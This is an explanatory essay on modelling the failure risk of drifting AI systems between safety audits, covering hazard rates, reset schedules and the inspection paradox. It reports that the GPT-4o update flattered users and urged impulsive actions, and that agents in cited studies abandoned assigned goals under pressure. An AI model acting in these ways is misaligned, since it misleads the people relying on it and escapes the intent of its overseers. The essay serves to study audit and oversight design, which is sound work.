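# Residual failure risk between periodic safety audits of AI systems whose behaviour drifts

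## Audits, resets and the risk that remains between them

A safety audit checks a deployed AI system at one point in time. Auditors may test the system, restore it to an approved state, or both. The system then runs until the next audit, and its behaviour can change in the meantime. Residual failure risk is the probability of at least one serious failure over a stated period in which every planned audit takes place.

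Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent passes an audit on 1 March, and its next audit is on 1 June. In between, it reads thousands of messages, issues payments and adds notes to its own memory, and the company that supplies its underlying model may update that model. The shop can conclude very little about a day in late May from the March pass alone, which shows only that the agent behaved acceptably in March on the tests the auditors ran. Any conclusion about May needs a further assumption about how the chance of failure changes after an audit.

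Audit rules tend to leave that assumption unstated. New York City accepts a bias audit of an AI hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, which, as Facchini points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), assumes that the tool stays much the same for that long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats annual audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but adds that findings about the most advanced AI can lose relevance much faster than an internal team can revisit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, warns of audit documents that go out of date within days or weeks. These views on how long an audit result stays valid differ widely, and none of them quantifies the risk between audits.

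The methods for estimating the risk that remains between audits are much older than AI. They come from engineers who test safety valves that may have jammed unnoticed, and from engineers who replace ageing parts before they break. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, compares the quality of a new product to a snapshot and its reliability to a motion picture of day-by-day operation. An audit is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show how an AI system behaves from day to day afterwards.

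### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Let u be the time in months since the last reset, which returns the system to its approved starting behaviour. The hazard rate, h(u), is the chance of failure per unit of time at time u, given no failure so far. NIST likens it to a car's speedometer reading, which holds for an instant and may differ a moment later. The rate is conditional on no failure so far because it measures the risk to a system that is still running.

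Adding up the hazard rate from the last reset to time u gives the cumulative hazard, H(u), which in symbols is the integral of h from 0 to u. The probability of getting from the reset to time u without a failure, the survival probability, is then

S(u) = exp(−H(u)).

The exponential can be derived by splitting the months into many short slices of length d. The system's chance of getting through a slice without failing is about 1 − h·d, and it must get through every slice, so these chances multiply. As d shrinks, their product approaches exp(−H(u)). The probability of at least one failure is therefore 1 − exp(−H(u)), which is very close to H(u) when H(u) is small.

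A worked example in NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* uses floods. A "100-year flood" has a constant rate of one per hundred years, so over ten years the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the probability of at least one flood is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. (The tempting answer, 10%, is slightly too high because it counts the occasional decade with two floods twice.)

For an AI agent whose behaviour drifts, meaning that it changes after the last audit for whatever reason, a flat rate may be a poor description. The example system used throughout has the hazard rate

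h(u) = 0.001 + 0.001u per month,

with an audit every three months on average. The first 0.001 is a background danger that exists even on the day of a reset, and the rest is drift, which adds another 0.001 to the rate with each month that passes. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody measured them on a real agent, and their virtue is that the arithmetic is easy: the cumulative hazard is H(u) = 0.001u + 0.0005u². If nobody resets the system, the figures run as follows.

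| Months since reset, u | Hazard rate, h(u), per month | Cumulative hazard, H(u) | Probability of a failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0040 | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.75% |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.0240 | 2.37% |
| 12 | 0.013 | 0.0840 | 8.06% |

Nearly half of the risk in the first three months falls in the third month. A shop that treated the March pass as equally good for March and May would be wrong, because the risk in May is more than twice the risk in March.

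### Constant, rising and falling hazard

A constant hazard, h(u) = λ, gives S(u) = exp(−λu). Such a system is memoryless, meaning its chance of surviving another month does not depend on how long it has already run. The flood is also memoryless, since ten dry years do not make a flood in the eleventh any more or less likely.

Only a constant hazard rate makes the chance of future survival independent of how long a system has already survived. If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of surviving a further s months, given survival for t months, is exp(−[H(t+s) − H(t)]). For the past to be irrelevant, this must equal exp(−H(s)) for every t and s, so H(t+s) = H(t) + H(s). Only a straight line through zero satisfies this, and its slope, the hazard rate, is constant. The example system does not have this property, because its cumulative hazard is 0.0075 over the first three months after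 a reset and 0.0165 over the next three months without another reset.

Hazard can also fall with time. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve seen in many mechanical and electronic products. The failure rate starts high, drops over several weeks to a few months as faulty units fail, stays level for most of the product's life, and rises again when materials wear out. Software does not physically wear out, but a newly released agent could plausibly fail more often in its first two weeks, while users find its bugs and engineers fix them.

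Whether resetting helps depends on whether the hazard rises or falls over time. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) studies random processes that are restarted repeatedly before they finish, such as a search or a chemical reaction. If "finishing" means failing, the results carry over directly. Restarts at fixed intervals postpone failure when the hazard is rising, but bring it forward when the hazard is falling, because each restart returns the process to its most dangerous period. An auditor may therefore do harm by rolling a settled agent back to its first version.

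A small literature examines how an AI agent's hazard changes within a single task, a question related to how it changes between audits. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute a human would need for the work, which would give every agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. In 2026 Ord withdrew the idea and concluded that hazard rates decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data pooled over many different tasks cannot show whether the hazard within a task is constant or declining. If half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.01, the average hazard starts at 0.055. After thirty minutes, most of the harder tasks have failed and the average among the survivors is about 0.016, even though the hazard of each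 task has not changed.

Ord measures human working time within a single task, while an auditor measures months since a reset, so none of this shows how a deployed agent behaves between audits. The warning about pooling still applies. A company that plots the failures of a hundred different agents against the agents' ages may see a falling curve even if none of them is improving.

### What an audit does to the system

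The word "audit" covers three quite different acts, and the mathematics treats them differently.

An audit may consist only of running tests and recording the results. Such an audit leaves the system unchanged, so the hazard rate is the same afterwards as before. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) follows an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored its recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Engineers made three deploys that changed the agent's behaviour in production during that period, so most of the evaluations passed without a deploy. In the paper's model, if repairs cannot respond to what an evaluation finds, the expected loss from failures is the same with or without the evaluation.

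An audit may also find a fault that engineers then repair, such as a way to talk the refund agent into paying twice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining, revised policies and tighter controls on what a system may do as the AI equivalents of fixing a machine. Such a repair removes one source of danger but does not change the age of the rest of the system. Zhang and Esposito treat each repair as a change to code, prompts or infrastructure whose effect is uncertain and can be negative.

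The audit may instead reset the whole system, returning u to zero and the hazard to its starting value. This is the strongest of the three and, for an AI system, the hardest to be sure of. Rolling back to the approved model version undoes later changes to the model but leaves the agent's stored notes in place. Clearing the memory removes whatever the agent has picked up in use, including text an attacker may have planted, but doesn't undo changes to the model. Restoring the original instructions fixes neither the model nor the memory. Retraining produces a new model, which counts as a reset only if tests show that it behaves like the approved one. Even a perfect copy of the March system may not have the same hazard as it did in March, because the agent's customers, documents and attackers have all changed since then.

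Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid once a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. A repair made in response to an audit can therefore make some of that audit's findings out of date. A rollback is not always possible either. Facchini audited four commercial models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used, and the fourth, still sold under the same name, no longer behaved as recorded.

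In the example system, the hazard depends only on the time since the last reset, so it matters a lot whether an audit resets the system or only measures it. Suppose auditors come every three months for a year and the system passes every time. The shop's file would show the same passes whether or not the visits reset the system. If each visit resets it, the probability of at least one serious failure in the year is 2.96%. If the visits only measure it and nobody intervenes, the probability is 8.06%, the same as with no audits.

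### The sawtooth

When each audit is a full reset and the audits are exactly τ months apart, the hazard rate repeats the first τ months of its original curve in every interval. Eliazar and Reuveni write time as t = nτ + u, where n is the number of completed intervals and u is the time since the last reset, so the hazard at time t is h(u). For the example system, the rate climbs from 0.001 to 0.004 over three months, drops to 0.001 at the audit and starts climbing again, forming a sawtooth on a graph.

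Survival follows from the same bookkeeping. To reach time t without a failure, the system must get through n full intervals and then a further stretch of length u. If each interval starts afresh, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

S(τ)ⁿ × S(u).

After eight months, the example system has completed two intervals and is two months into its third. Its cumulative hazard is 0.0075 + 0.0075 + 0.0040 = 0.0190, so the probability of a failure by then is 1.88%.

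The engineering literature contains another sawtooth curve that is easy to mistake for this one. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide for engineers who work with safety devices, plots the probability that a device is already broken without anyone having noticed. The failure rate λ is constant in that model, but the probability still rises between tests because a broken device stays broken until somebody checks it. It falls to zero at each test because engineers either find the device working or repair it. With λ = 0.001 per month and a test once a year, the probability climbs to about 1.2% just before the test and averages 0.6%, which is λT/2 for a test interval of T. The hazard sawtooth rises because the system itself becomes more dangerous with age, so it would be flat if the hazard were constant.

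Anyone quoting a single risk figure from such a curve has to specify which one, and the right choice depends on the decision at hand. The risk over a whole period is a probability, which for the example system is 0.75% over one three-month interval and 2.96% over a year of four intervals. The average risk is a rate, H(τ)/τ, which is 0.0025 per month. The peak is the hazard just before an audit, 0.004 per month, or 1.6 times the average. A system with a flat hazard of 0.0025 per month would have the same quarterly and yearly risk but no peak. The difference matters to someone who relies on the refund agent only in the last week before each audit, when the example system's risk is about 0.09%, compared with 0.03% in the week after a reset.

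### Fixed and memoryless schedules

So far we have assumed a fixed schedule, with audits exactly τ apart, so anyone can work out the next date from the last one. Audits can also follow a memoryless schedule, where they occur at random at a constant rate and the time since the last audit doesn't help predict the next. Eliazar and Reuveni call the corresponding ways of restarting a process "sharp" and "Poissonian".

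For the example system, a memoryless schedule with the same average spacing has a rate of one third of an audit per month. The probability that a gap lasts longer than x months is exp(−x/3). About 28% of gaps are shorter than one month, 37% are longer than three, and 13.5% are longer than six. However long it has been since the last audit, the expected wait for the next one is still three months.

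Unannounced audits can still be predictable. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes regular unannounced inspections in its most demanding level of assurance, but if an inspector always comes once a quarter on a secret date, the visit becomes easier to predict with each week that passes without one. A company still waiting in the last week of the quarter knows almost exactly when the inspector will come. A memoryless schedule, in which the time since the last audit does not help predict the next, must allow for two audits in one week or none for half a year.

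"Memoryless" can describe an audit schedule, where audits occur at random at a constant rate, or a failure process, where the hazard is constant. The two uses are easy to confuse, but either property can hold without the other. The example system can have random audits at a constant rate while its hazard rises every month, and a system with a constant hazard can be audited on the first day of every quarter.

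Eliazar and Reuveni show that restarts do not affect a process with a constant hazard, whatever the interval between them, because such a process is never any worse than new. An analyst who models audits as random at a constant rate, and then gives failures a constant rate too because the formulas look alike, has therefore assumed that resetting the system does no good.

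## How AI systems drift, and what drift does to the failure rate

Resetting the refund agent reduces its risk only if the hazard has risen since the last reset. That depends on what has changed: the vendor's model, the shop's own software, the agent's memory or its customers. Some of these changes take a minute and others take months, which affects the shape of the hazard curve.

### Where drift comes from

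The shop rents its model from a vendor and accesses it over the internet by name. The vendor can change the model behind that name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes, tested versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Those versions had different names, so the comparison could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

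*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 endpoints for changes over more than four months, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Every hour, the team sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team flagged a change only when one day's average differed from the next day's by far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of tracking, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints were tracked for a combined 6.9 years. When the team asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

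In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so even a tiny change to the model can shift which word it favours. Of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days, 8 changed and stayed changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. A public changelog confirmed that in one case the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

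If such changes occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a three-month audit interval is 19% at the lower rate (1 − exp(−0.86/4)) and about 45% at the higher. These figures don't measure the risk of harm, because both methods can detect a single step of extra training, and many of the changes they found may not affect anyone's refund.

Operators also change their own systems, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on one's own examples, can shift behaviour unrelated to those examples. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that feeds the same prompts to the approved model and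 the current one, scores both sets of answers, and accumulates evidence until there is enough to declare a change. When the researchers removed the safety training from copies of the model Llama 3, the test detected the change in even the least altered copies in almost 80% of trials, with false alarms below 5%. The test can only find shifts in behaviour that somebody has chosen to score, which in these experiments meant toxic language and translation quality.

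An agent's accumulated record is another source of drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal to pursue while managing a simulated stock portfolio, and pressured them to abandon it. All the agents drifted more when they were under pressure and the task was long. The report attributes part of this to agents copying patterns from earlier in their own record.

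In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with models from 2025. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal of maximising profit, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its 30 steps of drifting behaviour in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held consistently to the original goal. A shop that installs a better model but keeps the old agent's notes may therefore keep the drift. However, the experiment covers 40 steps of a simulation and does not measure how fast drift builds up over months of real use.

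Finally, an agent can fail more often because its users have changed. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito followed in 2026 interviewed a different population in August than in March. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April came through referrals, compared with 44% for jobs posted in August. A reset does not undo such changes, so this part of the hazard depends on the date rather than the time since the last reset.

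### Trend, wandering and step

The example system has a steady trend, meaning its hazard starts at a and gains b per month, so h(u) = a + bu and H(u) = au + bu²/2. Doubling the gap between resets doubles the background part of the cumulative hazard, au, and quadruples the drift part, bu²/2. In the example system, going from three months to six raises the background part from 0.003 to 0.006 and the drift part from 0.0045 to 0.018.

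Drift can also have no direction. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate either doubles or halves each month, with equal chance. If it starts at 0.001, after one month it is either 0.002 or 0.0005, which average 0.00125. After two months the average is 0.00156. The agent is as likely to improve as to get worse, but its expected failure rate grows by a quarter every month because doubling the rate changes it by more than halving it does.

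The general argument needs only a little more notation. Let θ be the agent's reliability, let it wander so that its variance grows by q per month, and let φ(θ) be the failure rate at reliability θ. Then the expected failure rate after u months is approximately

φ(θ₀) + ½ φ″(θ₀) q u,

where θ₀ is the reliability at the reset and φ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Zhang and Esposito assume that each gain in reliability prevents fewer failures than the one before, which makes φ″ positive, so the expected failure rate rises in a straight line. If φ were itself a straight line, wandering would leave the expected rate flat.

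A sudden step works differently. Suppose the agent is sound after a reset, with hazard a, until some event tips it into a bad state with a higher hazard b, where it stays until the next reset. Let such events arrive at a constant rate μ. The chance that the agent is in the bad state after u months is 1 − exp(−μu), so before we allow for any failures along the way, the expected hazard is

a + (b − a)(1 − exp(−μu)).

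This rises from a towards b because the chance that the event has already happened grows over time, even though the event is no more likely to happen in the third month than in the first.

The hazard rate proper counts only systems that have not failed yet. That lowers the figure somewhat, because an agent in the bad state is more likely to have failed and dropped out. Let π be the chance that an agent with no failure so far is in the bad state. New events raise π at the rate μ(1 − π), and failures lower it at the rate (b − a)π(1 − π), which gives

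dπ/du = (1 − π)(μ − (b − a)π).

π starts at zero and only increases, approaching the smaller of μ/(b − a) and 1. The hazard, a + (b − a)π, therefore keeps rising. If bad events occur at a lower rate than the failures they cause (μ < b − a), the hazard levels off at a + μ.

With a = 0.001, b = 0.051 and μ = 0.02 per month, a step model comes close to the example system.

| Months since reset | Hazard, steady trend | Hazard, sudden step | Probability of a failure by then, trend | Probability of a failure by then, step |
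|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0037 | 0.75% | 0.72% |
| 6 | 0.0070 | 0.0059 | 2.37% | 2.16% |
| 12 | 0.0130 | 0.0094 | 8.06% | 6.61% |

Nobody could use failure counts from a three-month interval to distinguish the trend from the step model, though they describe very different agents. Under the trend, every agent is four times as dangerous after three months as it was at the reset. Under the step model, 94% of agents are as safe as they were at the reset, and the other 6% suddenly became about fifty times as dangerous.

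In the step model, the hazard rises because there is a delay between the event and the harm. If the event is itself the failure, such as an update that immediately causes every refund to be paid twice, the hazard is constant at a + μ and regular resets don't prevent any failures.

### A step with known dates

An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a sudden step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five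 days from first release to complete rollback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. A quarterly audit built from the same tests would also have passed the update, even if it had come soon after the release. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

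Detection took about three days because users could see the behaviour and the company was watching their reactions. Less visible faults can last longer. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025 infrastructure bugs degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before anyone found the bugs, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

The GPT-4o case also shows that versions of a model with the same name can drift differently. In the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. The hourly tracking study found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints for programmers, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. A business that builds on a dated version faces less of this kind of drift than one that relies on a consumer product.

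### An agent that improved

Zhang and Esposito's 14 batches contain 2,611 recordings from the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored each recording on nine aspects of the interview, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito combined the nine scores into one index.

The index depended heavily on who scored the interviews. One reviewer scored every batch. Another joined in late May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. Batch alone explains 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%. The raw average stayed almost flat as the stricter reviewer took over about half the work, but the average corrected for reviewer differences rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August.

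This agent improved. The share of interviews with a problem in the structure of the conversation fell from 63% to 23%, and applicants' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. An auditor who restored the March version in August would probably have undone months of progress. However, engineers were working on the agent the whole time, and the firm kept no unevaluated part of the deployment for comparison, so the improvement isn't evidence that an agent left alone gets better.

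The share of interviews with a critical failure, such as lost data or a dropped session, rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5%. The rise came around a major release on 12 April, after which the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. This rise and fall fits neither a steady trend nor a single step. Some of the increase may be an artefact, since a fault in the recording system could have made working interviews look broken. Nearly three quarters of the critical failures were cases of audio and video out of sync, and at more than 30,000 interviews a week, even a 2.5% rate means several hundred failures a week.

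Most of the index's movement happened when the firm's records showed no release, which is the most useful finding for anyone relying on an old audit. The index typically moved an estimated 0.075 standard deviations in a week. The researchers expected this estimate to drop when they excluded the three intervals that contained a release, but it rose to 0.086. The largest single jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. An unrecorded configuration change, a vendor update under a fixed name, or a shift in who was being interviewed could explain the jump, but the data are not enough to tell which one did.

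From the weekly figure the authors worked out how long an evaluation stays informative. Each week without one adds 0.086², or about 0.0074, to the variance of the best guess about the agent. The release of 12 April, the largest they observed, moved the index by 0.20, and 0.20² is 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by 0.0074 gives a little over five weeks, and the uncertainty left over from the last batch brings it down to about five. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had taken place. (The same weekly figure goes into the authors' formula for the best interval between evaluations.)

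Five weeks is a loose estimate, with a 95% interval from 1 week to 21, because fourteen batches are too few to pin down a rate of movement. The calculation also assumes that the agent drifts a little every week, but the index moved in a few steps. When the index is allowed to jump freely in late May as well as at the releases, the rest of the record is consistent with no movement. Critical failures changed more gradually, but the drift that remains after allowing for the same jumps could be chance.

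### Why the hazard within a task is a different quantity

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* showed that pooled data cannot reveal whether an agent's hazard falls during a task, but it also offers a way to find out, using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, because the cumulative hazard is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are more likely, because the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first. The comparison still works when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

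Suppose the cumulative hazard within a task grows as tᵏ, where t is the time the task takes a person. If k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task. Two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. For GPT-5, 1/k is estimated at 0.30 in the older of two data releases from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Two successes at a one-hour task were therefore about as likely as one success at a 74-minute task.

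In that release the hazard appears to rise for all five leading models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). The newer release gives a weaker result. The strictest comparison, between runs launched at different times, was possible for five leading models and pointed clearly to a rising hazard for three (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex). When the analysis kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, the result was not clear for any of ten models. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

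All of this assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which cannot be tested with METR's data. If longer tasks are harder for AI in some way that human working time does not capture, the results could be the same without the hazard rising during any task.

Even a firm result on within-task hazard would not determine the hazard between audits. Suppose the refund agent becomes more error-prone the longer a conversation goes on, handles a thousand conversations a month, and starts each one afresh. Its within-task hazard rises steeply, but its expected number of failures is the same in the third month after an audit as in the first. The two hazards are connected only if something carries over from one conversation to the next, such as the agent's memory, or if the conversations get longer. If a shop gives its agent harder cases as it comes to trust the agent more,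 failures per month will rise even though the agent has not changed.

### Assumed decay and observed steps

Some theoretical work takes decay as its starting point. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment, the degree to which a system does what people intend, as a quantity τ between 0 and 1. Human oversight, T, pushes it up. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check, Δm, pulls it down:

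dτ/du = (1 − τ)T − ηΔm·τ,

where η sets how strongly the gap acts. Under constant oversight and a constant gap, alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm). With no oversight it decays exponentially, as τ(0)·exp(−ηΔm·u). That result follows from the equation, and the equation is an assumption. The authors do not estimate η or test the form of the decay against any deployed system.

In their model, the harm from unchecked work is proportional to 1 − τ. For a system that starts out perfectly aligned, harm therefore grows as 1 − exp(−ηΔm·u), the same curve that sudden steps produce on average. If a hundred agents each lose 2% of their alignment every month, they do about as much expected harm as a hundred agents among which 2% of those still sound go bad every month. An auditor would find a hundred slightly faulty agents in the first case and a few very faulty agents among many sound ones in the second.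 The auditor could not tell gradual drift from sudden steps using total harm over time, but the studies that looked at individual systems mostly found steps.

However, that evidence is biased towards steps. The hourly tracking study compared each day with the next and ignored small differences, so it could not have detected slow drift. We would also expect a vendor's changes to come in steps, because a model's weights stay fixed until someone replaces them. Slow drift is more likely to come from memory and changing users, the sources with the least data from real deployments. No one has tested whether steps occur at a constant rate, and the large differences between providers suggest that no single rate applies to all of them.

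None of these studies plots serious failures against time since a reset, which is needed to estimate h(u). The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore indirect. Systems change in steps between audits, some of those steps are harmful, and the chance that a harmful one has already happened grows with time. If harmful steps outweigh helpful ones, the example system's straight line is a fair approximation for the first few months after a reset. Judged by the index, harmful steps did not outweigh helpful ones for the interviewing agent.

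## Fixed and memoryless schedules when each audit resets the system

If the refund agent's hazard rises after a reset, its risk depends on the spacing of the audits as well as their number. Two shops that each pay for four audits a year can face quite different risks if one spaces them evenly and the other lets them bunch together.

To isolate the effect of spacing, suppose that every audit fully resets the agent and takes no time. Audits that miss a fault or repair only part of the agent need a different calculation. Suppose also that auditors schedule audits without regard to the agent's condition, so an agent in a bad state is no more likely than a sound one to be audited early.

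Counting failures requires a rule for what happens after one. The simplest rule is that the shop corrects the individual mistake and the agent continues with its hazard unchanged. Engineers call this minimal repair, which *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one* (2026) defines as returning a failed item to the working condition it was in just before the failure. The expected number of failures in a gap of x months is then exactly H(x), because a failure does not change the hazard curve. The alternative is to stop counting at the first failure. The two rules give nearly the same answer for an agent that fails as rarely as the example system, because a second failure within one gap is very unlikely.

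### Evenly spaced audits

Under a fixed schedule, the probability of surviving n complete intervals and then u months of the next one is S(τ)ⁿ × S(u), as shown earlier. The cumulative hazard up to time t = nτ + u is therefore nH(τ) + H(u), and dividing it by t gives the average rate so far. H(u) never exceeds H(τ), while nH(τ) grows without limit, so the unfinished interval matters less and less. The average settles at

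H(τ)/τ.

If the hazard is a + bu at time u after an audit, auditing at fixed intervals of τ gives an average failure rate of a + bτ/2. The example system, audited every three months, has a rate of 0.0025 per month, or 0.030 expected failures a year. Monthly audits would lower the yearly figure to 0.018, and audits every six months would raise it to 0.048. No fixed schedule can bring it below 0.012, the contribution of the background hazard a.

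### Audits at a constant random rate

Now let audits arrive at random at a constant rate of 1/τ per month, so that the average gap is still τ. Pick a moment long after the start and look backwards. The chance that no audit took place in the last u months is exp(−u/τ). The time since the last reset, which we can call the agent's age, therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. Averaging the hazard over that age gives the long-run failure rate:

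∫ h(u) × (1/τ) exp(−u/τ) du, taken from 0 to infinity.

For a hazard of a + bu, random timing gives an average failure rate of a + bτ, because the average age is τ, compared with a + bτ/2 under the fixed schedule. The background part of the risk stays the same, and the part that comes from drift doubles. The example system's rate rises from 0.0025 to 0.004 per month, or from 0.030 to 0.048 expected failures a year. Fixed audits every six months would give the same rate with half as many audits.

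A memoryless schedule takes time to reach this rate. If the agent starts fresh, its age after t months cannot be more than t, and its average age is τ(1 − exp(−t/τ)). With τ = 3, the average age is 0.85 months after one month, 1.9 after three and 2.6 after six. The expected number of failures in the first twelve months is 0.039, with 0.012 from the background hazard and 0.027 from drift. In the second year it is 0.048. Comparing the two schedules over only the first year therefore underestimates the long-run difference between them. The probability of at least one failure in the first year is 2.96% for the fixed schedule, about 3.8% for the memoryless one and 8.06% with no audits.

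The averaging argument is an approximation if counting stops at the first failure, because it ignores the fact that agents in long gaps are more likely to have failed already. The exact survival probability under a memoryless schedule, S_random(t), satisfies

S_random(t) = exp(−t/τ) S(t) + ∫ (1/τ) exp(−s/τ) S(s) S_random(t − s) ds,

with the integral running from 0 to t. The first term covers the case in which no audit happens before t and the agent survives on its own. In the integral, the first audit happens at time s, the agent has survived until then, and it must survive the remaining t − s months from a fresh start. An equation of this form holds for any distribution of gaps, and Evans and Ray (2024), in *Stochastic resetting prevails over sharp restart for broad target distributions*, solve it with a Laplace transform. When failures are rare, the solution stays close to exp(−M), where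 M is the expected number of failures found by averaging.

The averaging also works for schedules that are neither fixed nor memoryless. *Stochastic Resetting and Large Deviations* (2024) treats processes that restart after gaps of any distribution. In the long run, the weight on each age is the probability that a gap lasts at least that long, divided by the mean gap. Every age from 0 to τ is therefore equally likely if all gaps equal τ, while exponential gaps give ages with the same exponential distribution. The averaging requires only that the mean gap be finite, since otherwise the system never settles into a steady pattern.

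The same result has a simpler form. A gap of x months contributes H(x) expected failures and takes x months, so over many gaps

long-run failure rate = (average of H(x)) / (average of x).

Most of what follows comes from this ratio.

### The inspection paradox

If audits follow a memoryless schedule and are three months apart on average, a randomly chosen day falls an average of three months after the last audit, rather than the month and a half one might expect. It also falls an average of three months before the next audit, so the gap containing that day averages six months, twice the average for all gaps.

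Probability theorists call this the inspection paradox, and the usual illustration is a bus stop. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain that a passenger who arrives at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day. If the buses run at exact intervals, the passenger waits half an interval on average. If the buses arrive at random at a constant rate, the average wait is a full average interval, the same as it would be just after a bus had left.

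The derivation takes three steps. Let the gaps between audits be x₁, x₂ and so on. A random moment falls in gap j with probability xⱼ divided by the sum of all the gaps. Given that it falls there, the average time since the last audit is xⱼ/2. Multiplying the two and adding over all gaps gives

(sum of xⱼ²) / (2 × sum of xⱼ).

Over many gaps this approaches the mean squared gap divided by twice the mean gap. Let CV, the coefficient of variation, be the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The mean squared gap is τ²(1 + CV²), so

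mean time since the last audit = τ(1 + CV²)/2.

Pal and colleagues derive this average for the wait until the next bus. The time since the last bus has the same average, because a random moment is as likely to fall near the start of a gap as near the end. A fixed schedule has CV = 0, which gives τ/2, the lowest average possible for any schedule with mean gap τ. A memoryless schedule has CV = 1, which gives τ.

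Spacing two audits unevenly over six months raises the example system's expected number of failures. With two three-month gaps, the expected number is 0.0075 + 0.0075 = 0.0150. With gaps of one month and five months, it is 0.0015 + 0.0175 = 0.0190. Compared with a three-month gap, the one-month gap has 0.006 fewer expected failures and the five-month gap has 0.010 more. The longer gap covers five of the six months and gives the hazard more time to climb.

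Real schedules usually fall between fixed and memoryless because some audits are delayed. Suppose the gaps still average three months but have a standard deviation of a month and a half, giving a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5. The mean time since the last audit rises from 1.5 to 1.875 months, and the example system's expected failures rise from 0.030 to 0.0345 a year. The extra risk over a fixed schedule is proportional to CV², so this schedule has a quarter of the extra risk of a memoryless one, which has a CV of 1.

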